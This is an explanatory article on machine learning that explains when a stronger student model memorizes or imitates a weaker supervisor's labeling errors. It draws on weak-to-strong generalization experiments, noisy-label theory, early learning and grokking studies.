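# How Training Choices Decide Whether a Strong Model Memorizes Its Supervisor's Errors

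## How a supervisor's mistakes get into a trained model

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from labeled examples, such as photographs labeled with the object in each, emails marked as spam or not, or pairs of chatbot replies with a note of which is better. The labels come from a supervisor, who may be a person, a team of paid annotators or another model. The supervisor's mistakes matter most when the student, the model being trained, could do the task better than the supervisor can. This can happen when a developer uses a small, cheap model to label data for a large one, or asks people to grade work they cannot fully check. The student may become more accurate than its supervisor, or it may learn to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. The outcome depends partly on the mistakes themselves and partly on the developer's choices about training time, data, loss function and model size.

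### Training on labels

For each input, a classifier outputs a probability for every possible label. A loss function turns the gap between those probabilities and the supervisor's label into a number, and the training algorithm lowers that number by adjusting the model's weights in small steps. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy. For a single label it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to that label:

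loss = −ln p(label)

A student that gives the label a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61.

The algorithm takes the training examples in batches, and one full pass through them is an epoch. Training may last one epoch or hundreds. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can go back to an earlier state of the model. They also keep some examples out of training. The student cannot have memorized the labels of these held-out examples, so its accuracy on them estimates how well it will do on new inputs, provided the labels are correct. If the same faulty supervisor labeled them, the score measures how often the student agrees with the supervisor.

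The training loss has the same limitation. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss for an example as the difference between the prediction and the label value. This definition doesn't depend on whether the label is correct. Suppose a supervisor marks a fraudulent invoice as genuine, and the student gives "fraudulent" a probability of 0.99. The student is right but incurs a loss of 4.61, and the next step moves its weights toward "genuine". The push is strong because, with two classes, the gradient at the student's output has size 0.99 for this invoice, compared with 0.01 for an invoice whose label the student gives a probability of 0.99. Correct labels protect the student early in training because they usually outnumber wrong ones and networks tend to fit them first.

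### Memorization and imitation

A mistake can enter the student in two ways. The first is memorization. When an annotator occasionally clicks the wrong button, nothing on the invoice predicts the error, so the student can fit that label only by storing something particular to that invoice. This usually takes repeated passes over the data, because one small training step on one example rarely outweighs the steps from many similar invoices with correct labels.

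An annotator who approves every invoice from a familiar vendor makes mistakes that follow a rule, and the student can lower its loss by learning that rule. This is imitation, and the student will repeat the mistake on invoices that nobody has labeled. Imitation can happen in a single pass through the data, because each invoice from a familiar vendor reinforces the same rule. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports a sign of this in strong language models trained on labels from much weaker ones. The strong models' accuracy against the true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch.

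The word "memorization" needs some care. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, complain that many works use it as a synonym for learning or fitting. The definition they favor, which comes from the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman, compares models trained with and without a given example:

mem(i) = Pr[model outputs label i, trained with example i] − Pr[model outputs label i, trained without example i]

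Suppose 95% of models trained with the mislabeled invoice classify it as genuine, and 3% of models trained without it do. The score is the difference, 0.92, which means the models memorized the label. If 90% of the models trained without the invoice also classify it as genuine, the score drops to 0.05. Those models learned the mistake from other invoices, which is imitation. Computing the score takes many training runs, but it makes the distinction between memorization and imitation exact.

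Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, isolated memorization by training a small network on images of handwritten digits after replacing some of the labels at random. They measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on the wrong labels, given the true digit. This dependence grew on the training images as the network fitted the wrong labels, but stayed near zero on held-out images whose wrong labels were drawn afresh by the same procedure. The wrong labels followed no rule that the network could learn and apply to new images, so it memorized them individually.

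### What a perfect fit would produce

With unlimited data it is possible to work out exactly where training on a supervisor's labels leads. Fix one input, and let q(k) be the probability that the supervisor gives it label k, and p(k) the student's probability for the same label. The expected cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ q(k) ln p(k) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the supervisor's labels, which the student cannot change. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when p equals q. A student with enough capacity and training data to reach the minimum therefore matches the supervisor's label probabilities on every input.

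If the supervisor is deterministic, always giving the same input the same label, then q puts all its weight on that label. The student learns to give that label too, right or wrong, so its accuracy equals the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues accordingly expect perfect imitation given infinite data. The same holds when the labels are probabilities, because a student that matches a supervisor's 70–30 split also picks the same answer.

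A student can avoid learning a supervisor's mistakes if they are random. If an annotator mislabels a random 20% of inputs, q = 0.8 for the true label of every input, so a student that matches q and outputs its most probable label is always right. More data therefore brings the student closer to the truth if the mistakes are random, but closer to the supervisor if they follow a rule. Random mistakes can still leave a pattern if there are enough of them. In one set of runs, Baygorrea and Gomes gave every training image a random wrong digit. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the only pattern in the labels was that an image never received its true digit.

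Real training stops short of this limit. Data are finite, runs are brief, and some students cannot represent every error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the effect of limited representation for a student that is linear in its labels and trains on squared error. Write the supervisor's output as the truth plus an error e. In the simplest version, the student keeps only Pe, the part of the error that lies within the space of functions it can represent, and its risk is

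student's risk = A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the risk it would have had with correct labels. They give two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, while the student's risk is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The whole difference comes from whether the largest error falls outside what the student can represent. Fine-tuning all the weights of a network breaks the linearity that the result rests on. A large language model can also represent a great deal, so limited capacity probably does little to protect it.

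The student's starting point may matter more. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a student that learns from a fixed, slightly wrong supervisor. A student that started close to the truth quickly became more accurate than the supervisor, but over 2,000 training steps its error gradually rose back toward the supervisor's level. A student that started far from the truth never beat the supervisor. This fits the argument above, because the loss is lowest when the student matches the supervisor exactly, and a student that starts close to the truth passes near it on the way there.

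### Memorized fraction, retained fraction and performance gap recovered

Two of the three numbers that recur in the evidence describe the student's outputs on wrongly labeled training examples, so computing them requires knowing which examples those are. The memorized fraction, M, is the share of these examples on which the student outputs the wrong label it was given. The retained fraction, R, is the share on which it still outputs the true label. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training labels are wrong. If the trained student repeats the wrong label on 150 of those 1,000 examples, gives the true label on 800, and gives some other label on 50, then M is 0.15 and R is 0.80. With only two possible labels, M and R add up to 1.

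M is rarely zero, even for a student that has memorized nothing. If a network mistakes 6% of all fours for nines, it will match about 6% of the fours mislabeled as nines. Baygorrea and Gomes estimate this chance level from the student's confusions across each true class and correct for it with (M − chance) / (1 − chance). With M at 0.15 and chance at 0.03, the corrected value is about 0.12. The correction does not distinguish memorization from imitation, because if the supervisor's errors follow a rule, a student that has learned the rule will have a high M without memorizing any labels.

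The third number, performance gap recovered or PGR, looks at accuracy on new inputs. It needs a strong ceiling, which is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Burns and colleagues introduced the measure, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out as a formula:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

With a supervisor at 70%, a ceiling at 90% and a student at 80%, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the faulty labels did not lower the student's accuracy, 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means that it is worse. When the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5, so small gaps make PGR unreliable. A PGR of 0 does not prove imitation, because a student that makes as many mistakes as its supervisor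 scores 0 whether the mistakes are the same or entirely different.

### The weak-to-strong experiments of 2023

Much of the evidence on language models goes back to the experiments that Burns and colleagues ran at OpenAI. Their question was how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available to test, they put a small model in the place of the human. Supervisors and students were pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, and the compute behind them spanned seven orders of magnitude. ("GPT-2-level" in their results describes a small member of this family, and the original GPT-2 took no part.)

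The procedure had three steps. First, a small model was fine-tuned on correct labels to make the supervisor. The supervisor then labeled examples it had not trained on, because its answers on its own training examples would be unusually accurate, and a larger model was fine-tuned on those labels. Finally, the larger model was fine-tuned on correct labels to find the ceiling.

| Task | What the student predicts | Data for supervisor and student | Student's training |
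|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two answers, classes roughly balanced | Half each | 2 epochs |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | 50,000 puzzles each | 5 epochs |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two replies a person preferred | Half each | 1 epoch |

The label was the supervisor's single most likely move in the chess task and a probability in the language and preference tasks. The "correct" labels in the preference data were human judgments, so the best a student can do there is agree with the human raters. According to the paper's appendix, the language runs stopped early, based on accuracy against the supervisor's labels on held-out examples, while the chess and preference runs went to the end. The paper's discussion of student size describes students trained without early stopping, which does not match the appendix's account of the language runs.

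Students trained with no special method beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the margin varied widely. On the language datasets, PGR was above 20% even for the widest gaps between supervisor and student, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. On the preference data, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

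These figures are now a historical baseline for plain fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compares human researchers with nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on chat preference data. Two researchers spent a week tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five further days. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The full account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, adds two reasons for caution. The agents could have their predictions scored against the true labels as often as they liked, which a developer with only a faulty supervisor could not do. And when the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

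Burns and colleagues named two differences between their setup and people supervising a superhuman model, both of which could make their results look too good. They call the first imitation saliency. Models that learn from human text are likely to become very good at predicting what a person would say, so they may find a person's errors easy to imitate. The student models in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting their supervisors, which were small language models. Larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones did, but this may not hold with a human supervisor.

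The other difference is pretraining leakage. The students' pretraining data probably included many of the test tasks in some form, such as science questions on web forums, so the weak labels only had to bring out an ability already learned from human text. A superhuman ability might have no such examples in the pretraining data and might be harder to bring out. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by training hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, on labels from a weaker model. The early checkpoints failed to beat the supervisor, but later ones succeeded. That pattern would appear whether pretraining taught the task itself or only useful general features.

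In a smaller test that bears more directly on leakage, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise two vision models pretrained without any labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 58% and 42% respectively, so weak labels can bring out an ability that a model never saw demonstrated. However, both students were linear classifiers on frozen features, which have far less capacity to copy a supervisor's errors than a fully fine-tuned network.

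## The order in which networks learn right and wrong labels

A large network can fit every label in its training set, including labels unrelated to the inputs. In most experiments with random errors, the student fits the correct labels several epochs before the wrong ones, so it can learn the task before it absorbs its supervisor's mistakes. A short calculation explains this order and helps explain the exceptions.

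### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10 a label drawn at random from the dataset's ten classes. They then trained several standard image classifiers on these labels without changing any settings. A small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy, and a plain network with one hidden layer reached 99.3%. Both did no better than guessing on test images, because the random labels had no relation to the images. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

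Zhang and colleagues show that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labeling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, and the networks in the experiment had over a million. A student will therefore rarely be too small to memorize its supervisor's mistakes.

The experiments also provided weak evidence about the order of learning. Networks trained on random labels began to fit them only after several passes through the data, and then finished quickly. When the team randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, but test error rose gradually with the share of random labels rather than jumping to chance level. The networks had learned the task from the correct labels and also memorized the wrong ones. Test error at the end of training doesn't show which happened first.

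### Simple patterns before exceptions

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with between 20% and 80% of the training labels randomized. Accuracy on correctly labeled validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones.

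Arpit and colleagues also measured how complicated the learned functions were by counting the validation images whose predicted class would change after an alteration too small for a person to notice. A high count means the boundaries between classes run close to many images. The count rose steeply as the networks moved from fitting real labels to fitting random ones. The team concludes that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize.

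In another test, researchers trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points. With the true labels, the network classified many images correctly in almost every run and many others incorrectly in almost every run. With random labels, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. So networks don't learn even correct labels all at the same time. They learn images that fit a common pattern early, and may learn a correctly labeled but unusual image late.

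### Learning curves for mislabeled examples

In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked a network's predictions on the mislabeled training images themselves, about which validation accuracy gives only indirect evidence. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a widely used image classifier. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, but it later switched to their wrong labels.

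Baygorrea and Gomes give detailed timings for a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights. They trained it on the 60,000 MNIST images for 200 epochs, in batches of 256, with the Adam optimizer. In the main runs, each wrong label was equally likely to be any of the nine wrong digits. The table gives averages over ten runs at each error rate.

| Wrong labels | Retained fraction at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | Epoch when memorized fraction reaches 10% | Epoch when it reaches 50% | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
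|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 0.957 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 0.938 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 0.828 | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels at every error rate, and it still gave the true digit for nearly all the mislabeled images. By epoch 200 it had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, which had lowered its test accuracy to close to the share of labels that were correct.

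Test accuracy peaked five to eight epochs before the memorized fraction reached 10%, so a developer who watched only the memorized fraction would notice the decline in test accuracy late. The memorized fraction also leaves out some of the damage, because a mislabeled image can go through a stage where the network predicts neither its true digit nor its wrong label. With 80% of labels wrong, 36% of the mislabeled images were in this state around epoch 16.

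The results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and with several other optimizer settings, as long as the errors stayed uniform. However, all the runs used the same small architecture and artificial errors.

A network could still learn from labels that were 80% wrong because the true label was the most common one in each class. The wrong labels were spread over the nine other digits, so each wrong digit appeared on about 9% of the images in a given class, while the true digit appeared on 20%.

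### Why shared features come first

Suppose a supervisor labels invoices as fraudulent or genuine but flips a random 20% of the labels. Suppose also that all fraudulent invoices share one telltale feature. As long as the student relies only on that feature, it gives every fraudulent invoice the same probability, p, of being fraudulent.

With cross-entropy loss, each example pulls on the student's score by the difference between its label and p. An invoice with the correct label pulls the score up by 1 − p. An invoice with the wrong label pulls it down by p. Averaging over the 80% and the 20% gives

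net pull = 0.8(1 − p) − 0.2p = 0.8 − p

| p | Pull from correct labels | Pull from wrong labels | Net pull toward the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.18 | −0.10 |

An untrained student starts near p = 0.5, where every example pulls equally hard. Because 80% of the labels are correct and 20% are wrong, the net pull is strongly toward the correct labels. As p rises, each correct label pulls less because the student's prediction is already closer to it, while each wrong label pulls more. The two sides balance at p = 0.8, and above that the wrong labels pull p back down.

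At the balance point, the student classifies all of these invoices correctly, including the mislabeled ones, so its retained fraction is 1. But its average loss is still 0.50, and the shared feature cannot lower it further. Each wrong label now pulls with a strength of 0.8 and each correct label with only 0.2. The student can reduce the remaining loss only by memorizing, which means using details specific to each invoice, such as its number or an odd amount, to treat similar invoices differently.

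Memorization is slow because only one example pulls on such a detail. With 10,000 fraudulent invoices in the training set, the initial pull on a detail found in one of them is 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005. The pull on the shared feature is 0.3, which is 6,000 times stronger if the two features have the same scale. The detail must also outweigh what the student has already learned before the student outputs the wrong label. At p = 0.8, the log-odds in favor of the true class are ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

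The gap is smaller for real inputs, because a photograph or document has thousands of details peculiar to it, and their effects can add up. Whether the network still learns the shared feature first depends on the combined strength of those details.

### A proof for linear classifiers

Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs in a simple model. The inputs form two clouds of points in d dimensions, one centered on a vector v of length 1 and the other on −v, each with standard deviation σ in every dimension. The supervisor redraws a share Δ of the labels by coin toss. Half of the redrawn labels come out correct, so Δ = 0.4 means that 20% of all labels are wrong. The student is a linear classifier trained from random weights by gradient descent on cross-entropy.

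The theorem applies when σ is small enough and the number of dimensions, d, is slightly below the number of examples, n, with d/n between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. With probability approaching 1 as n and d grow, the steps in an early phase of training then point largely toward v, the direction that separates the true classes. The student's accuracy on the mislabeled examples, measured against their true labels, starts at about 50% and exceeds 99.99% by the end of this phase. Meanwhile, the correctly labeled examples have less and less influence on the steps, and the mislabeled ones have more. If training continues indefinitely, the student memorizes every wrong label.

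The need for a small σ fits the invoice calculation. Each point's scatter acts as one large peculiar detail with a squared length of about σ²d. Only one of the n examples trains the student on that detail, so its effect on the student's output is proportional to σ²d/n, which is roughly σ² when d is close to n. The shared direction has a squared length of 1, so it dominates early training only if σ² is small.

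Early learning also occurs in a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, so it is not unique to deep networks. The proof covers only random errors and two classes, in the limit of very large n and d. For deep networks, Liu and colleagues rely on their experiments and on the fact that the label enters the gradient in the same way, through the difference between the student's probability and the label. They used the result to design early-learning regularization, a penalty that keeps the student close to its own early predictions.

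### How far the weights must move

The order also shows in how far the weights move from their initial values during training. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) studies a network with one hidden layer whose inputs fall into tight clusters. Inputs in the same cluster share a true label, but the supervisor mislabels some of them. The classes correspond to numbers between −1 and 1, at least δ apart, and the network trains on squared error.

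Li and colleagues' theorem holds when up to a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong. With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2, so a quarter of the labels in every cluster can be wrong. If the network is wide enough and the clusters are distinct enough, then after a limited number of steps it assigns the true class to every training example, including the mislabeled ones. Its weights are then still close to their initial values. Li and colleagues also prove that the weights must move much farther to fit the wrong labels, which takes many more steps.

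A small change in the weights has nearly the same effect on all members of a cluster because their inputs are nearly the same. The network's outputs for the whole cluster therefore move together, toward the label that most of its members have. To fit one mislabeled member, the network must give very different outputs for almost identical inputs, and small changes to the weights cannot do that.

Li and colleagues also trained a network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST. When half of the training labels were randomized, the network matched the true labels of nearly all the training images after a few iterations, but after 200 epochs it had fitted the randomized labels almost perfectly. The theorem covers a narrower case, in which the network starts from random weights and only its first layer is trained. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

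Repetition matters as well as distance. Xu, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Learning with Noisily Labeled Data*, point out that during the first epoch every example is new to the student. The current weights cannot depend on an error the student has not yet seen, so each step is, on average, a step on the loss over all possible data, where random errors cancel out. Under fairly strong assumptions about the loss, they show that the student's expected error on correct labels after one epoch shrinks roughly in proportion to

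log(m) / ((1 − γ)m)

where m is the number of correctly labeled examples and γ is the share of examples with random labels. Random labels slow learning down without changing its direction.

From the second epoch on, the student trains on the same errors again, so this argument no longer holds. Xu and colleagues prove that further training does no harm if the share of correctly labeled data is high enough. They suggest, but do not prove, that it raises test error when that share is below some threshold. In Baygorrea and Gomes's runs, training past the first few epochs was harmful even with 20% of labels wrong, and the best epoch came earlier as the share of wrong labels rose.

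### Wrong labels first in modular arithmetic

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reports the opposite order. The networks learned addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers went into the training set, and a chosen share of those received a wrong answer drawn uniformly from the other 112. Each student network had one hidden layer of 17 to 4,097 units. Every update used the whole training set, so an epoch was a single update, and most runs lasted 200,000 epochs.

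At the start of training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose earlier than accuracy on the correct ones. The difference was modest, but it appeared with four optimizers and in both small and large networks. It was greatest when few labels were wrong.

Their explanation compares gradients. Let g_c and g_w be the summed gradients of the loss on correct and wrong labels, and N_c and N_w the number of examples of each. A small training step then reduces the loss per example at the rates

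correct labels: g_c · (g_c + g_w) / N_c

wrong labels: g_w · (g_c + g_w) / N_w

Liu and Lu found that at the beginning of training, the gradients from correct and wrong labels (g_c and g_w) partly opposed each other, yet the network learned both kinds of label, and learned the wrong ones faster. They attribute this difference to the small number of wrong labels, N_w, which gives each of them a stronger push. This explanation is incomplete, because a small N_w also magnifies the negative term g_w · g_c, which slows the learning of wrong labels.

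The arithmetic itself may be part of the reason. The first number of a pair does not by itself help predict the answer, so the correct labels have no simple shared feature like the one all fraudulent invoices had. For a fixed first number, every second number gives a different answer, so no two correct labels among those pairs agree. But a wrong label is always the right answer to some other pair with the same first number, and that pair is in the training set about half the time. Whatever the network learns about the first number alone will therefore help it fit wrong labels more than correct ones. This advantage shrinks as the other labels become less reliable, which matches the larger gap that Liu and Lu saw at low error rates.

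They also report the effect on MNIST, but the evidence there is much weaker. A three-layer network trained on the full batch gave these accuracies:

| Share of labels wrong | Update | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10.87% | 2.86% |
| 5% | 2 | 6.47% | 46.29% |
| 20% | 1 | 10.75% | 2.89% |
| 20% | 2 | 5.71% | 48.09% |

After one update the network was bad at recognizing digits, and there is little sign that it had begun to fit particular wrong labels, although it matched more of them than of the correct ones. If the wrong labels are uniform over the other nine digits, the memorized fraction expected by chance is (1 − accuracy on correct labels)/9. This is 10.8% at both error rates after the first update, and 6.0% and 5.8% after the second. The measured fractions are very close to these values.

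The same objection does not apply to the arithmetic results. With 113 possible answers, the chance rate is below 1%, and the networks went on to fit the wrong labels almost completely. But arithmetic does not always produce this order. Transformers trained on it can learn the rule first and memorize wrong answers later.

### Learning the rule after memorizing

In the same experiments, the larger networks soon reached 100% accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, but their accuracy on new pairs stayed low until much later. Researchers first described this delayed generalization, known as grokking, in networks trained on modular arithmetic with correct labels. Liu and Lu found that it also occurs when some labels are wrong, and that it comes sooner when fewer are wrong. With two of the optimizers, AdamW and Muon, it also tended to come sooner under stronger weight decay, which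 keeps shrinking the weights during training. One plausible reason is that a general rule can produce the same answers with smaller weights than memorizing them would require, so weight decay gradually favors the rule.

Grokking reverses the usual advice about training time, because the network learns the rule only after it has memorized the labels, including the wrong ones. A developer who stopped training at memorization would have a model that repeats the mistakes and hasn't yet learned the rule.

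Test accuracy fell as networks approached the width at which they could just fit every training label, then rose again in wider networks, even though these had memorized all the errors. This pattern is known as double descent. The gains leveled off with some activation functions, and networks trained with stronger weight decay had to be wider to fit every label. Wider networks also memorized faster.

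Surprisingly, networks trained with 80% of the labels wrong still learned addition, but the errors they had memorized largely hid this in their outputs. Liu and Lu showed this by breaking down each hidden unit's weights into waves of different frequencies and keeping only the strongest. The filtered network was almost perfect on new pairs. The discarded part generalized poorly but still reproduced many of the wrong labels.

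The filter depends on knowing in advance that the solution to modular addition is periodic, but it does not supply the solution itself. The waves must also line up with each other in a particular way, and the network had learned that alignment during training. Removing the hidden units that seem least important requires no such knowledge, but it helped much less. In a transformer trained on the same task, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. Filtering is not yet a practical way to remove memorized errors from a student, because for most tasks nobody knows what the rule looks like inside the network.

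A network can therefore store both a rule and its exceptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for simpler models, using data in which some labels follow a rule and others are random facts to memorize. With enough spare capacity, one model can learn the rule and memorize the facts, although the setting that is best for learning the rule may make the model worse at recalling the facts. The analysis concerns the fully trained model, so it doesn't show which is learned first.

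### When correct labels come first

The correct label has to be the most common one for each kind of input, which is a stronger requirement than a low overall error rate. Li and colleagues' result requires this to hold in every cluster. Human errors are often concentrated in particular kinds of input, so a supervisor who is wrong on 10% of all invoices may be wrong on 80% of those from one vendor. For that vendor's invoices, the net pull is toward the wrong label from the first step, and the student learns the mistake as early as it learns anything else.

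A narrow majority of correct labels is also risky. In a second set of experiments, Baygorrea and Gomes made every wrong label the next digit up, so a mislabeled 3 was always a 4. With 40% of labels wrong, the true digit still had 60% of the labels in each class, but a single wrong digit had the other 40%, whereas uniform errors would have given each wrong digit about 4%. After one epoch the memorized fraction was already 0.21, compared with 0.008 under uniform errors. Almost all of this was at chance level, which means the network was predicting the next digit for some images in each class, whether or not they were mislabeled, well before it memorized individual errors.

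Correct labels must also share features that the student can use from the start. Digits and photographs have such features, but in modular addition the network must first discover the rule. Which features are usable depends on the student as well as the task. A pretrained model may already represent features that an untrained one would need thousands of steps to learn. This is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding that only later pretraining checkpoints outperformed their supervisor.

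Batch size may matter too. Liu and Lu argue that small batches should weaken or remove the early advantage of wrong labels, since the network is then pushed toward a given wrong label only when its example is in the batch. Their MNIST measurements cover the first two updates. Baygorrea and Gomes took their first reading after an epoch of about 235 updates, so their curves would not have shown a brief reversal at the start. Such a reversal would also matter little to a developer, who is unlikely to stop training after one or two updates.

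Even where all these conditions hold, the order applies to typical examples. Arpit and colleagues found some correctly labeled images that networks still got wrong after an epoch in almost every run. A student can't easily distinguish a correctly labeled invoice of a rare kind from a mislabeled invoice of a common kind, because few other examples support either label. Stopping training early enough to avoid the supervisor's mistakes may therefore also prevent the student from learning some of the correct labels.

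## Finding out whether the supervisor's mistakes are predictable

Stopping training early protects a student only from mistakes that it would otherwise learn late, which are mostly random errors. A student can learn predictable errors, which follow a pattern in the input, as quickly as it learns the task. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students. A developer who knows only that 20% of the labels are wrong can't tell whether the student will end up near 80% accuracy or near the accuracy it would reach with correct labels.

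### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix, using a setup that let them control how easily the student could copy its supervisor. They ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and recorded its internal activations as a list of d numbers for each question. The supervisor was a logistic regression that used only the first k of these numbers. They trained it on correct labels for 10,000 questions, then used it to label another 13,000. The student was a logistic regression on all d numbers, so it could reproduce all the supervisor's answers by ignoring the extra numbers.

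The student was barely more accurate than its supervisor. On test questions, it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then took the correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student became far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it ended up about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips.

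Suppose a supervisor follows a rule that is right 80% of the time on a task with two answers, but on a random 20% of inputs it accidentally clicks the answer it didn't intend. Its labels are right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A student that behaves as in the third version will reach about 80% accuracy, and more labels from the same supervisor won't improve it much further.

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels for their language datasets, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. They started from the correct labels and flipped them for random examples, the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident, or the examples it got right most confidently. PGR varied widely between these sets. The students fitted the longest-prompt errors much faster than a real weak model's errors, while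 students trained on random errors often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues stated the supervisor's answer in every prompt, so the student could fit the supervisor's labels by copying one word. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

### Errors made by people and by keyword rules

Experiments with artificial errors show that structure matters, but a developer needs to know what real errors look like. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training photographs, with three workers per photograph. A single worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three was wrong 9% of the time. The team also built a deliberately bad set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one.

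For comparison, they generated synthetic errors that confused the same classes at the same rates. If workers called 25% of trucks cars, the synthetic labels did so too, but for randomly chosen trucks. The two versions differ only in whether the error depends on the particular photograph. A ResNet-34 with standard training reached these test accuracies, compared with 92.9% on correct labels:

| Label set | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with synthetic errors |
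|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| First worker | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| Worst of three workers | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

The 9% of human errors that remained after the vote lowered the network's accuracy by 5.2 points, nearly as much as the 6.2-point drop from 40% synthetic errors. Voting removes mistakes that only one worker makes, so the errors left are on photographs that mislead most people.

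The network also memorized human errors more readily than synthetic ones at the same error rate. However, Wei, Zhu and colleagues counted a photograph as memorized once the network gave any class a probability above 0.95. A network that has learned that people mistake a certain kind of truck for a car will also be confident about such trucks, so this measure counts imitation as well as memorization.

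On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, human errors lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points more than synthetic ones. One likely reason is that the synthetic labels reproduce the class confusions in the human labels, which were already harmful. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, one wrong label was more common than the right one. Some of the human "errors" were also reasonable answers. Workers often chose "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, where the official label is "flatfish".

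In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found a similar contrast in text using BERT, an early pretrained language model far smaller than current ones. When they replaced 70% of the labels in a four-topic English news dataset with random wrong ones, test accuracy fell by only about 10%. For news in Hausa, they used labels from keyword rules, such as marking a text as "Africa" if it named an African country or capital. About half of these labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35%.

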